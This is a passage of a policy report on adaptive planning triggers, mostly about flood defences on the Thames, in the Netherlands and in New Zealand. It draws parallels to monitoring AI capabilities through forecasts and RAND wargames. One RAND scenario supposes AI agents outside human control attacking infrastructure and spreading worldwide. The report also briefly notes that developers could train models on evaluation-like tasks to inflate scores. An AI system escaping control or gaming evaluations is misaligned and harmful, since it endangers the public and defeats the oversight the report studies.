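The same signpost could not reliably show when the dam had become safer than necessary, because the change from one in 10,000 to one in 12,000 was too small. Adding readings from four neighbouring stations improved detection but still left a noticeable risk of error. An authority could therefore use this monitoring system with some confidence to decide on a higher dam, but with much less confidence to decide on a smaller one.

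A calculation for the invented coastal town shows why averaging helps. Suppose the highest water level of the year now averages 2 metres, with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, and the sea wall stops meeting its standard when that average reaches 2.3 metres. The council sets its trigger halfway between, at 2.15 metres. If the yearly levels are independent and normally distributed, the chance of each error is about 31 per cent with one year's reading, 13 per cent with a five-year average and 1 per cent with a twenty-year average.

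However, a twenty-year average reflects conditions about ten years ago if the sea is rising steadily, so the council would have to add that delay to its lead time. It could use more gauges instead of more years, but nearby gauges record many of the same storms. Five gauges with a correlation of 0.5 with one another would provide less information than two independent gauges. Raso and colleagues ignored this correlation when they added the neighbouring stations, but acknowledge that it would reduce the benefit.

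Raso and colleagues also implicitly treat today's conditions and tipping-point conditions as equally likely, because they add the two expected costs without weighting them. If planners thought the tipping point much less likely, they would choose a higher trigger. If they could not agree on its likelihood, they could not agree on the best trigger, but they could still use the separate curves to see what each choice would risk. Raso and colleagues accept that choosing a trigger is partly political, because false and missed alarms may harm different people.

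### Counting small floods before large ones

Coastal planners may be able to use minor floods as a warning of major ones. As the sea rises, every storm starts from a higher level, so minor and major floods both become more frequent. A New Zealand team used this to design a signal, a trigger and a tipping point that planners could read from a single tide gauge. Each is reached when five storm tides exceed the height set for it within ten years.

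| Stage | Height that counts as an event | Events in ten years today | Events that mark the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signal | Reached with an 18 per cent chance each year today | About 1.8 | 5 |
| Trigger | Reached with a 5 per cent chance each year today | About 0.5 | 5 |
| Tipping point | Reached with a 1 per cent chance each year today | About 0.1 | 5 |

If the sea did not rise and storms in different years were independent, five events at the signal height would occur in only a few per cent of decades, and five at the trigger height in far fewer than one decade in a thousand. Officials have to count several events, so a single exceptional storm cannot set off the plan.

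The team combined tide records from six New Zealand sites with projected sea levels under three emissions scenarios. Across all of them, the median ten-year period began in 2030 for the early signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the tipping point. They were 80 per cent confident that the signal would come before the tipping point, but only 50 per cent confident that the trigger would. They also found it hard to choose a reliable warning that would never come decades too early.

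These dates leave less time than they seem to, because each marks the start of a decade in which officials count events. If the fifth event at the trigger height came at the end of its decade, officials would recognise the trigger in 2053, a year before the tipping-point decade began. A council that needed 20 years to build a wall would have to start at the early signal, or count fewer events and accept more false alarms.

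The same numbers do not work on every coast. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, sea level varies mostly with the tides, and extreme levels are only slightly higher than common ones. A small rise in the sea therefore makes rare levels frequent, and the stages follow each other too quickly. At Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, storm surges are much larger, so the tipping point chosen for New Zealand would come far later, even though a single surge could do severe damage. The team had to choose different heights and counts for those places.

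They also assumed that storms would keep their present pattern and only the average sea level would change, which is why frequent small floods are informative about rare large ones. If storms became stronger, the largest floods could rise much more than the smallest, and officials counting minor floods might notice the growing danger too late. The team recommended adding other evidence, such as insurers withdrawing cover or residents no longer tolerating the damage.

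### What the modeller supplies

In all these studies, the modeller decides how the simulated world behaves, which actions are available and how well they work. In the Schiphol simulation, the runway always opens five years after flights pass 450,000, and no lawsuit or change of government interferes. If the plan reaches a trigger for reassessment, the model records this and continues with the old plan.

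Real people do not follow triggers so reliably. Haasnoot and colleagues turned their Rhine histories into a game in which students and water professionals managed an invented stretch of river, and ran the scenarios more than 50 times. Players usually began with modest measures because they could not agree on anything more ambitious, then accepted major flood works after a flood. In one session with policy analysts from the Dutch national water programme, 50 years passed without serious flooding and one analyst concluded that no measures were needed, but two large floods followed within the next ten years.

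In another exercise, the researchers revealed a history of the river in 25-year stages. Almost all the participants chose to wait in 2025 and again in 2050. By 2075 two peak flows had occurred, and everyone wanted to act immediately, but no more peaks came before 2100. The exercise shows that people responsible for long-term planning can wait for a disaster before acting, which none of the simulated authorities did. It does not show that they would ignore an agreed trigger, because they had none to follow.

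A researcher could run some of the same tests for AI. They could use the doubling times discussed earlier to simulate thousands of possible histories of METR's time horizon and count how often quarterly evaluations would give enough warning. Random variation would probably cause less trouble than it does on the Rhine, because a quantity that doubles within months soon stands out from the noise. However, AI companies, unlike a river, can react to being measured. They can train their models on tasks similar to those in an evaluation, which might raise the measured time horizon without a matching rise in danger.

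The larger difficulty is again the lack of an accepted model linking capability to harm. Without one, researchers can calculate how often a test will detect a given time horizon, but not whether existing safeguards are still enough at that point. They would also have to guess how much harm a missed alarm would cause and how well many responses would work. Engineers can estimate how much protection another half-metre of dike provides, but there is no comparable calculation for most AI safeguards. A simulated company would also always apply its safeguards on time, even if a competitor was about to release a stronger model.

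In exploratory modelling, the approach used for Schiphol, researchers can run a plan under many different assumptions to find those under which it fails, so they don't need to agree on one model. Kwakkel and colleagues still used a single model of the airport and varied the conditions around it, because they considered the workings of an airport fairly well understood. For AI, researchers would also have to vary the relationship between capability and harm, and they have little evidence for deciding which versions of that relationship to leave out.

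## Adaptive plans in use on the Thames, in the Netherlands and in New Zealand

Somebody has to take a signpost's reading, decide what it means and persuade other people to pay for the response, whereas in a simulation the authority acts as soon as the signpost reaches its trigger. Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017), in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, therefore ask who should monitor what, when and for whom. Monitoring achieves little if the people who notice a change are not connected to the people who can act on it. In their work on Dutch signposts, Haasnoot and colleagues call this connection "institutional connectivity" and list it as a criterion for a good signpost.

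### How rising seas wear out the Thames Barrier

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan covers the tidal river from west London to the North Sea. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, wrote it with local partners, and the government approved it in 2012. The best-known defence it covers is the Thames Barrier, a row of gates at Woolwich in east London that has been in use since 1982.

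According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the walls downstream of the barrier have to hold back storm tides. The walls upstream, in central London, only have to hold back ordinary high tides, because the agency closes the barrier when it expects a storm tide. As the sea rises, more of the ordinary high tides will be too high for the upstream walls, and the agency will have to close the barrier more often. Frequent closures hold up ships, affect water quality and leave less time for maintenance, which makes the gates less reliable.

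The agency's limit is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. The upstream walls therefore reach their tipping point when the barrier would have to close more often than this, although the walls may still be in perfect condition. If the owners raise the walls by about half a metre, the agency can let higher tides through and close the gates less often.

The agency has fixed the heights that the defences must reach at each stage and changes only the dates. The original plan was based on a sea level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100, but planners could adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The agency can bring the work forward if projections worsen a little, or switch to another pathway if they worsen a lot.

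The agency has seven options for the barrier. It could improve the existing one, with or without four areas of marshland to store flood water, or build a new one further east, at either Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. The other three options add locks and a second set of gates to one of these barriers, so that the barrier could close on many ordinary high tides and still let ships through. The agency says present sea-level projections don't justify the cost of double gates, but it expects to need them by 2120 whichever option it chooses first. Much later, it may have to convert the barrier into a barrage that shuts out the tide permanently.

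### Ten indicators

The Environment Agency checks ten indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten years. It completed the first check in 2016 and published a summary in *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). The results of the second check came out in February 2021 under the same main title. The table compares the two checks.

| Indicator | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | Rose 4.5 mm a year from 1999 to 2014, slightly faster than the plan assumed | Rose 3.6 mm a year from 1990 to 2018, close to the plan's projection |
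| Extreme water levels | No trend in storm surges, and no data on waves | New starting levels, higher for spring tides and lower for storm tides |
| River flows | No trend in the highest flows | 93 per cent of the flows studied had increased over 30 years, possibly by chance |
| Condition of defences | 98 per cent fair or good | 97.5 per cent up to the required condition, against a target of 98 |
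| Barrier operation | No trend in closures | No statistically significant increase in closures |
| People and property | 1.3 million people and 551,000 homes | 1.42 million people and 586,000 homes |
| Erosion and deposition | Little information on recent changes | Erosion across the estuary |
| Habitat | No accurate measurement of tidal habitat | Tidal habitat up 2.5 per cent |
| Planning and the river's social value | A method, but no results | First count of social and cultural assets |
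| Attitudes to flood risk | Little change in a national survey | Public survey cancelled because of the pandemic |

In 2016 the agency concluded that the plan needed no changes, even though it had no results for one indicator and only partial data for several others. It argued either that the missing information did not affect the level of flood protection or that the plan already allowed for the uncertainty. The agency was probably right, but it was judging its own plan. It had more outside help for the second check, when the Met Office reviewed the indicators for sea level, extreme water levels and river flows.

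The most obvious candidate for a trigger during this period was the winter of 2013–14, when the Thames Barrier closed exactly 50 times by the agency's later count. One winter cannot breach the agency's limit of 50 closures, because the limit is an average over several years, but Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long-term flood plans* reported that the agency had exceeded it for the first time. Heavy rain was the main cause of the closures. The barrier was built to keep out the sea, but the agency also closes it when the river is high to protect parts of west London. In 2016 the agency could find no trend and left the plan unchanged. Up to mid-2020, only two other years had more than ten closures.

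The condition of the defences came closer to triggering a prepared response. In 2021 the share of defences in the required condition was below the target, and the Environment Agency said it would prioritise repairing the substandard ones. But it was responsible for maintaining only 12 per cent of the fixed defences by number and 39 per cent by length. For the rest, it had to work with councils, companies and private landowners. In London it can use an Act of 1879 to maintain a neglected defence and charge the owner, but it has no express power to force owners in the outer estuary to maintain their defences.

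### Earlier deadlines after the ten-year review

The Environment Agency published the revised plan in April 2023, a year later than it had intended. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the main changes.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose an option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
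| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the chosen option working and raise downstream defences again | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The agency moved the date for choosing an option ten years earlier but kept the date for having it in operation. It had decided that it needed more time for planning and approval before construction, so it now allows 30 years instead of 20. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream work from five years to between ten and 15, which means that planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 to meet a 2040 deadline. In both cases the agency had underestimated its own lead time, an error that tide gauge measurements could not have revealed.

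London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) attributes the change in the upstream deadline, by contrast, to more frequent use of the barrier as the sea rises. But the closure record showed no significant increase, so the agency was responding mainly to projected closures. It had adopted the highest of the new national projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and a higher starting level for spring tides. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that informed the agency's decisions about deadlines. The tool simulates many possible futures to estimate how often the barrier will close, accounting for tidal cycles, storm surges, river flow and improvements in forecasting.

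Forecasting matters because the agency also closes the barrier when it is unsure how high a tide will be. The plan assumes that by 2040 every forecast will be accurate to within 20 centimetres. Almost all forecasts were that accurate in 2021, but if the rest do not reach that standard by then, the upstream walls may need raising sooner, even if the sea rises as expected.

The review also gave some support to putting off large decisions. In 2012, planners favoured either improving the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023, the agency found little economic difference between these and two other options, so it decided to keep them all open. If it had committed to one of the favourites in 2012, it would have lost that choice.

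To keep its options open, though, the Environment Agency needs rights to land for all of them until it chooses one, and land along the estuary is in great demand. The agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* says it will prepare a plan for securing this land by 2030. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole programme from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion. This is about 50 per cent more than the 2012 estimate, partly because of inflation and partly because the defences are deteriorating faster than expected.

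Some of the prepared actions also leave particular people worse off. To reduce closures, the Environment Agency intends to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods from 2035. Its *West London Communities Information Page* explains that if the agency keeps closing the barrier this often, the gates will not be reliable enough for their original purpose. People in west London will lose some of their current protection, and the agency's *West London Communities project* is looking for alternatives. Because this action has a date, the agency can start talking to residents without waiting for a monitoring reading, but it still has to find something to offer them within nine years.

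### Whether 2040 is early enough

The agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its website on 6 August 2026. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026). The officials said the gates were closing more often than anticipated, and they expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035. A replacement could take up to 30 years to build.

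If those figures are right, work would have to start between 2020 and 2030. The official deadline of 2040 for choosing an option would be at least ten years too late, and the right moment might already have passed. Thirty years is a plausible estimate, because the first barrier took about that long. The flood that prompted it was in 1953, construction began in 1974 and the Queen opened it in 1984.

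The published closure figures alone do not justify urgency. The barrier had closed 173 times when Carbon Brief wrote about the winter of 2013–14, and the total is now more than 221, according to Rosanes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*. That is roughly four closures a year since then, far below the tipping point of 50. The officials may have relied on projections, or on evidence about the gates' condition, since Rosanes also mentions that the structure is degrading faster. Either would be a legitimate reason to act. Waiting until closures averaged 50 a year would leave no time to build.

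Cost may matter as much as timing. The newspaper put the cost of a new barrier at £20 billion or more, which exceeds the agency's estimate for the entire programme to 2100. Rosanes also reports that some in the agency doubt enough landowners will cooperate in raising the upstream walls. If the walls cannot be raised in time, the barrier will have to close more often.

Critics had already asked for an earlier decision. In PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, one critic warns that the country is not planning for extreme weather fast enough and will pay more later. The agency replied that its roadmap for choosing an option "could result in a decision being made before 2040". So far, the agency has changed the plan's dates at a scheduled review, using new projections and better estimates of lead time, but no measured trigger has led it to switch from one major defence to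 another.

### The Dutch Signal Group

The Delta Programme is the Dutch government's plan for flood protection and fresh water. Its planners use more judgement in monitoring than the Environment Agency does. They rely on a Signal Group, whose members come from the national weather service, the statistics office, the water authority Rijkswaterstaat, universities and research institutes such as Deltares, which specialises in water. The group advises the Delta Commissioner, the official in charge of the programme.

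According to the Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management*, the group uses eight indicators to look for timely and reliable signals. Its members consider what the signals could mean for the programme's preferred strategies and discuss them with regional representatives. The programme can adjust its strategies every year and evaluates them more thoroughly every six years. The group advises on whether a change deserves a response, but politicians and officials decide what to do.

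Besides the weather and the sea, the Dutch signal group watches social and economic conditions, new knowledge and technology, and political preferences, at home and abroad, according to its letter of November 2024 (Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma, 2024). Its 2021 advice covered new climate reports, that year's floods in Limburg, urban adaptation and lessons from the coronavirus pandemic, according to the Delta Programme (2021). It also considered whether the country should explore "transformative strategies". This freedom allows the group to notice dangers that nobody had listed in advance, but there is no fixed trigger against which to check its judgement.

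Research on Antarctic ice is the clearest example of a signal that led to action. The strategies adopted in 2015 allowed for a sea-level rise of up to one metre. Scientists then found that Antarctic ice might melt faster than they had thought, and Deltares studied what this could mean for the Dutch coast. Kwadijk, who led the 2010 study of tipping points, says in Dutch Water Sector's *10 years Deltares* that the challenge might be so great that "we need to rethink the capacity of our classical engineering".

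The Signal Group warned that sea-level rise might be accelerating, and in 2019 the Minister of Infrastructure and Water Management responded by starting a multi-year research programme. The Delta Programme's *What is the Sea Level Rise Knowledge Programme?* says the aims include a clearer picture of what is happening in Antarctica and of how far the existing strategies could cope.

This was a response to monitoring, and it came before a measured rise had overwhelmed any Dutch defence. The government paid for research into whether it would need to move to a new pathway, but it did not move to one. That matches the advice of Haasnoot and colleagues that a weak signal can justify a study but not a large dike. An organisation that wanted to delay an expensive decision might do the same, and an outsider would find it hard to tell the difference without knowing whether the programme had agreed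 beforehand which findings would change the strategies.

An external evaluation published by the Delta Programme (2022) recommended giving the Signal Group a more visible position, linked to the Delta Commissioner, and a clear communication strategy to make the group and its advice better known. It also recommended resetting the group's mandate so that it would look for physical and socio-economic signals relevant to the programme and leave internal progress to others. These problems relate to Hermans and colleagues' last question, for whom the monitoring is done, because the group was producing advice that too few people knew about.

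Researchers outside the programme have had similar concerns. *The practice of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* notes that little is known about how the Dutch approach works in practice, and concludes that policymakers at all levels need a better overview. In *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts*, Dutch scientists and policymakers describe limited collaboration between their two professions. Although the Signal Group already existed, they recommend research into how far early warning systems can help policymakers decide in time.

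The people who developed the theory also help to run the system. The Delta Programme's *Signal Group* lists van ’t Klooster in the core group and Haasnoot among the members, and both co-wrote the 2018 paper on choosing signposts. This is a sensible use of expertise, but the group's good opinion of its own methods is therefore weak evidence that they work.

### New Zealand: local plans and property owners

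New Zealand's central government gives advice on coastal hazards, but local councils have to draw up and carry out the plans. The guidance by Lawrence and Bell sets out a ten-step cycle in which councils find out what is happening on their coast and what matters to the people there, choose and implement pathways with signals and triggers, and monitor the results.

In Hawke's Bay, three councils and local Māori groups used pathways to plan up to 2120 for the coast around the city of Napier, between Clifton and Tangoio. In 2018, two community panels recommended short-, medium- and long-term actions for the stretches of coast most at risk. Detailed work on triggers was left for the next stage.

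The councils then had trouble agreeing which of them should be in charge and who should pay. One was a regional council and the other two governed the city and the district, so each could argue that coastal protection was partly another council's job. They asked a former judge, Raynor Asher, to review the question, and he advised that the regional council should take responsibility. The panels had done the part of the work that the pathways method describes in most detail. The delay came from deciding who should lead and pay, which can't be settled with a pathway map. No trigger had failed, because the councils were still working out how to pay for the first actions, and the plan moved forward because of Asher's review rather than monitoring.

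Property owners can also contest the evidence behind a plan. On the Kāpiti Coast, north of Wellington, the district council added lines showing projected erosion to the official reports that people consult when buying a house. Owners challenged this in the High Court, and the council later withdrew the lines. Owners would have the same reason to object to a trigger for retreat, since a house loses value once buyers know that a certain gauge reading could lead to its removal.

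The law may prevent the prepared action too. New Zealand's Resource Management Act of 1991 generally allowed people to keep using a lawfully built house even if the district council later changed its planning rules. A district council that reached its trigger for retreat could therefore stop new building but could not clear existing houses through its district plan. To clear them, it would have needed the regional council's cooperation or money to buy the houses. Planners who include retreat in a pathway have to check who has the power to carry it out, preferably decades in advance.

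### What a scheduled review can catch

A sceptic could argue that triggers had little to do with these changes. The Thames deadlines moved because the agency had promised to review them, and the Dutch responded after a group of experts interpreted new research. An ordinary plan with a review clause might have worked as well.

A good reply is that the review is itself part of an adaptive plan. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* commits the agency to a check every five years and an update every ten, whether or not anything seems wrong. The 2023 changes depended on this schedule, because the agency had no indicator for how long planning permission takes or how the costs of different barriers compare. A scheduled review also makes inaction visible. In 2016 the agency had to publish its reasons for leaving the plan unchanged, and critics could examine them.

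However, reviews have to be frequent enough to keep up with the danger. At the recent rate, the sea at Southend rises about two centimetres in five years, so a check every five years will rarely miss much. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double 15 times between two such checks. An AI company could also review its plan on fixed dates, but it would need to do so every few months and whenever it trained a much stronger model.

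Reviews can also delay action, because officials who receive worrying evidence can set it aside until the next review, particularly if the response is expensive. The Thames plan will face this problem soon. The agency is due to review the barrier options by 2030, which is early enough if the barrier lasts until 2070 but very late if it has to be replaced in 2050.

### Why so few triggers have had a full test

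To test a trigger fully, planners would need a signpost to pass it, an authority to take the prepared action, and enough time afterwards to see whether the action was ready when needed. None of these three cases has completed this sequence.

The main reason is that the plans are young compared with the changes they address. The sea at Southend is rising 3.6 millimetres a year, so it has risen about five centimetres since the government approved the Thames plan in 2012. The first defences do not have to be raised until 2040. In the New Zealand study that counted small floods, the median decade for even the early signal was the 2030s. There has been time to see whether governments will keep monitoring and hold the reviews they promised, but hardly any to see whether they will make the large, unpopular changes that come later.

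Successful adaptation can also prevent researchers from learning whether the agency would have responded to a limit in time. If London raises its upstream walls by 2050, for example, the Thames Barrier may never reach its limit of 50 closures a year on average.

AI companies might get results sooner, since their signposts can pass several triggers in a year. They would still have to record each trigger before it was reached and publish what they did once it was. Otherwise, outsiders could not tell which events had been tests.

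## Expert judgement and crisis exercises

Planners without an accepted model of a danger have to ask experts where to set a trigger and when they expect it to be reached. In *The value of structured expert judgment to help assess climate adaptation*, Magnan, Li and colleagues (2025) see a role for structured expert judgement alongside numerical indicators even in climate adaptation, where planners have plenty of measurements. People planning for advanced AI depend on judgement much more, so its quality matters.

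### A workshop on speed limiters

*Evaluating Adaptive Policymaking using expert opinions* (van der Pas, Kwakkel and Van Wee, 2012) describes a study in the Netherlands in which 18 people (transport experts, policymakers and representatives of interested groups) turned a government plan into an adaptive one and then gave their opinions of the method. The plan was to introduce devices that warn drivers who speed or physically prevent them from speeding. Research suggested they could cut road deaths by up to 59 per cent, but nobody knew whether drivers would accept the devices or who would be liable if one failed.

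The participants typed their ideas anonymously on laptops, so that nobody could dominate. They listed the plan's strengths and weaknesses, chose actions, signposts and triggers to address them, and then considered how the resulting plan would perform in some unlikely events. One worry was that if the government forced limiters on notorious speeders, the public would come to see the milder devices as a punishment too. The participants decided to count hostile articles and set the trigger at five in the national media. They had no model of public opinion with which to check whether five was the right number.

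Straight afterwards, they rated 17 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and answered some open questions. The table gives some of the median ratings from the fuller account by van der Pas (2011), in *Clearing the Road for ISA Implementation?*

| Statement about adaptive policymaking | Median rating |
|---|---|
| It allows policymakers to learn | 4 |
| It increases the chance of reaching this plan's goals | 4 |
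| Under deep uncertainty, its expected benefits exceed its expected costs | 4 |
| It takes more time than making a fixed policy | 4 |
| It costs more than making a fixed policy | 3 |
| It fits current Dutch policymaking practice | 3 |
| It fits the current political and administrative setting | 2 |

In the open questions, 13 of the 18 participants named political barriers. They doubted that any politician would approve a plan that listed its own uncertainties, or announce in advance that the government might have to rethink it completely. Seven complained about the cost or time, and four thought an adaptive plan would be hard to explain. Five feared inconsistency. For example, officials might keep defending a policy with one small action after another, even after taking so many that they should have reassessed it.

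Fourteen participants also said that the method differed little from ordinary policymaking. Some explained that officials already think through scenarios and prepare responses, but do so in private. They expected politicians to resist making the weaknesses and triggers public. Two participants argued that fixing actions in advance would leave officials less free to respond than they are now.

The participants thought the Dutch were unlikely to use the method any time soon. They were too pessimistic about water policy, because the Delta Programme adopted adaptive strategies in 2015. But they may have been right that fixed triggers would be the hardest part to get accepted, because the programme relies on the judgement of its Signal Group instead.

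These results are expectations, because nobody had carried out the new plan. No second group planned for the same devices in the usual way, so the participants could compare the method only with their own experience. The researchers classed the workshop with games for real decision-makers, but van der Pas acknowledges that none of the participants was a decision-maker. Walker, one of the method's originators, supervised the thesis. The original plan was cheap, consisting mainly of a publicity campaign and a few months of staff time. A government that would lose little if its plan failed has little reason to pay for contingency planning, and the participants might have judged the costs differently if they had been planning a dam.

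### Forecasts of AI test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people who did unusually well in past forecasting tournaments. In November and December 2025, it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. A company that relied on the median forecast to plan new safeguards for that score would have expected to have five years to prepare them.

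However, the problems change over time. GPT-5.2 earned its score on the set for the third quarter of 2025, and AI systems may do worse on later sets, although the institute will still count the result as at least 33 per cent. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast was equivalent to solving about two. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each problem would solve between two and eight about 95 per cent of the time, so GPT-5.2 could have come close to the forecast on a different set. But the institute says experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three earlier tests, so chance probably does not fully explain the gap.

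In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public about METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

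The experts were forecasting the record at the end of December, so their median could still be right, but only if the best model by then beat the Mythos preview by only about 18 minutes. Their forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months from the April record, close to the average since 2019 and much slower than the recent trend. The median expert expected a model to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, a model would reach eight hours before the end of 2026.

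Planners can learn more from the spread of forecasts than from the median. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. On the programming test, the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030. A company that needs a long lead time would be safer planning on the forecasts of faster progress, particularly as the median forecasts have tended to be too late.

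### Moving dates for general AI

Forecasts of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, are harder to check. The institute's demanding definition requires a system to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

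Predicting what a panel will agree on is not quite the same as predicting what will be true, and the difference is easy to miss. After readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* criticised how the institute had presented an earlier question about what a panel would agree on, it revised the post and the underlying report.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people, has given earlier dates, but these have not always moved in the same direction as test scores. Its date for AGI moved from March 2030 to November 2032 between February and April 2025, according to AEI (2025), a Washington think tank. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that the median was about 2033 by early 2026. The review describes the Metaculus forecasts as having moved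 earlier, which is true since 2020, when the median was about 2070.

A forecaster can be surprised by a programming score and still expect AGI later than before, because they may have decided that such scores are weak evidence about other kinds of work. But these dates are poor triggers because they move. A company that had promised to start preparing when the Metaculus date came within six years would have started in February 2025 and been free to stop in April.

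Sarma and colleagues give further reasons for caution. Experts have no track record on AGI that would show how far to trust their dates. Studies of past predictions found that people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they made the prediction, although the data were limited. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap may be justified, since employers would also have to adopt the machines, but adoption seems unlikely to explain all 69 years. More discussion may not resolve disagreements. In one tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate.

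The review therefore advises decision-makers to prepare for several scenarios and agree on concrete triggers for reconsidering their assumptions. For planners who assume that AGI is far away, its two example triggers are AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both are closer to usable triggers than a date is, but neither would meet Dewar and colleagues' requirements that a signpost be unambiguous and hard to misrepresent. Planners would still have to specify how often a system must succeed at such projects and what counts as "substantially" automated. AI companies are best placed to measure how far their own research is automated, but the review concedes that competition may make them reluctant to share the results.

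Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers corrected invented references and overstated claims. They checked every reference, but readers should still check the original studies for any figure a plan depends on.

### An attack by an unknown enemy

RAND has also asked people to act out the crises that such forecasts concern. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 players spend two hours as members of a National Security Council committee that advises the American president. RAND used the same format in 1995 for an exercise on information warfare. It ran that exercise six times and refined its ideas after each run, according to *Strategic Information Warfare*. Rich Girven, who described the goal of the AGI exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", reported that RAND had run its AGI scenarios 52 times by October 2025.

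*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

In the first turn, the players learned that someone had attacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government did not know who was responsible. The players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

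| Suspected attacker | What players thought the United States should do | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| An AI system outside human control | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The players saw that they could not do all of this at once, because China was unlikely to cooperate closely with a country that was mobilising against it. They looked for "no-regret" actions that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But because they could not rule out more attacks, they leaned towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. By contrast, most of the Dutch planners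 in the river exercise had waited when the evidence was unclear, although nothing had yet flooded in their case.

An attack on this scale would pass almost any trigger, yet the players still did not know which response to begin. A week passed before they learned that AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems around the world. A plan for such an event needs a second signpost to help identify the attacker, and its lead time must include the time needed to read that signpost.

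By then, the players wanted several things that they did not have:

- specialists who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system and trace its origin
- a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them
- a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, with backup systems
- communications that the AI agents could not have compromised
- a back channel to China, set up before the crisis
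- a detailed response plan

The scenario's designers had withheld the attacker's identity, so players unsurprisingly wanted to know it. The other requests are more informative, because the players had to work out for themselves what stopped them from acting. RAND analysts picked the main issues from notes of the discussions. Their report often gives the number of runs in which a subject came up, but not the number of players who supported each response, so readers cannot tell how widely the players agreed.

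### A company that claims to have AGI

In another scenario, the United States learns that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario.

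The players had to judge technical claims they could not verify, from a company with an obvious reason to exaggerate. Their advice depended on what they understood by AGI, how much time they thought the government had to respond, and whether they believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Players most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those most worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

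More information would have settled only part of this. The players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. Independent tests could show what the company's system can do, but not whether safety matters more than a lead over China. The government could decide in advance which tests a company must pass and who will run them, but it would still have to choose between the two aims.

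### Testing prepared plans

Players in an exercise do not live with the consequences of their advice. They can recommend disconnecting a water system without having to answer to the people who lose water, as real officials would. The Robot Insurgency players did ask how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, but had no estimates to use. Exercises are therefore more reliable for identifying missing information and equipment than for predicting what a real committee would decide.

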